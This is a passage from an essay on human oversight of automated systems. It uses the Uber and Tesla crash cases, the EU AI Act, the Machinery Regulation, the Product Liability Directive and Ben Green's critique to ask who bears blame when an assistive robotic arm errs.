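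On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it recognised an emergency, a built-in one-second delay held back its braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving.

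Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's description well, since only the person nearest to the machine faced criminal punishment for a failure that the company's decisions had made more likely.

But Vasquez deserved some of the blame. The Safety Board found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Given how badly people monitor automation that rarely fails, Uber should have expected such lapses. The argument for calling her a moral crumple zone is that so little of the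 blame reached anyone else in the criminal courts, although Uber did settle with Herzberg's family.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company shared responsibility with the driver for a fatal crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed.

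In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the fatal Autopilot crash, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

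Tesla has appealed, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber supports Tesla and argues that the verdict would create a duty to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, since the jury held the driver primarily responsible. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages.

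If the verdict stands, it will show that a human override doesn't always protect a manufacturer. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of responsibility, which makes it easier to hold both the driver and the company accountable. A criminal court must decide whether each defendant is guilty, and what one person did in a car is often easier to prove than what a company did over several years. The two cases suggest that the kind of legal proceeding affects who is held accountable, but they can't show how often moral crumple zones occur.

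The wheelchair user is more exposed than either driver because she is both the operator and the victim. If others wrongly blame her for the spill, she may lose compensation for her injury.

### What European law requires

European Union law deals with oversight before an accident and compensation afterwards in separate acts.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override it and bring it to a safe stop. These requirements cover most of what the wheelchair user needs for real control of the arm, but they don't specify how much time a person must have to act.

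A robotic arm that compensates for a disability is likely to count as a medical device. The AI Act then treats it as high-risk only if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. If it is high-risk, a care home that uses it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a person who uses it privately at home doesn't have this duty.

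None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second, which is the relevant one for the arm, to 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For machines whose behaviour evolves as they operate with some autonomy, it requires control systems that keep them within their defined task and movement space and let people correct them at all times. Where relevant, such machines must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. Their software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Medical-device law takes priority for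 the wheelchair arm, but it incorporates machinery requirements that are more specific than its own.

Such records could show whether the arm mistook the beaker for a mug. However, the Regulation provides for them only to let authorities check that a machine complies, so it gives an injured user no right to see them.

The new Product Liability Directive gives her a better chance. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not at fault. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

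The user still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But if she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so the manager's failure to read the email would not reduce it in the first accident. The victim's own fault can, which gives a manufacturer a financial reason to argue that she should have stopped the arm. A stop button makes that argument easier. The results of an override test with people who have weak hands would help a court judge whether she could have stopped it.

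A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence would probably fail for the accident in low sunlight, since anyone could have tested the arm near a window. The user can therefore be compensated even if Matthias's gap in blame remains.

A claim that the care home was careless falls under national law, not the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

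### Can oversight excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that, because the policies give the impression that someone is in control, they legitimise flawed algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff.

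Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the plan.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it demands more than putting a human in the loop. It places duties on the provider and mentions automation bias by name. The Act also separately requires risk management, accuracy and robustness, so a company can't lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system just because somebody is watching it. This is a good answer to the charge that the Act relies on oversight alone, but a weaker one to Green's first criticism, because people who are aware of automation bias aren't immune to it.

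Another reply is that imperfect oversight still prevents some harm. If a user stops 38% of the arm's mistakes, removing her stop button would make the arm more dangerous. But Green's argument doesn't require removing it. He describes the danger of a manufacturer treating the button as a reason to sell an arm it would otherwise consider unsafe.

His proposal is about governments, and a public vote on every assistive robot would be excessive. Some users might also reasonably accept a risky arm because the alternative is to wait for a carer whenever they are thirsty. But the demand for evidence applies here too. Before the manufacturer counts the user's override as a safeguard, it should have to show what share of staged mistakes people with hands like hers can stop. If they can stop 38%, the manufacturer has to deal with the other 62% itself, by making the arm safer or restricting what it may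 carry.
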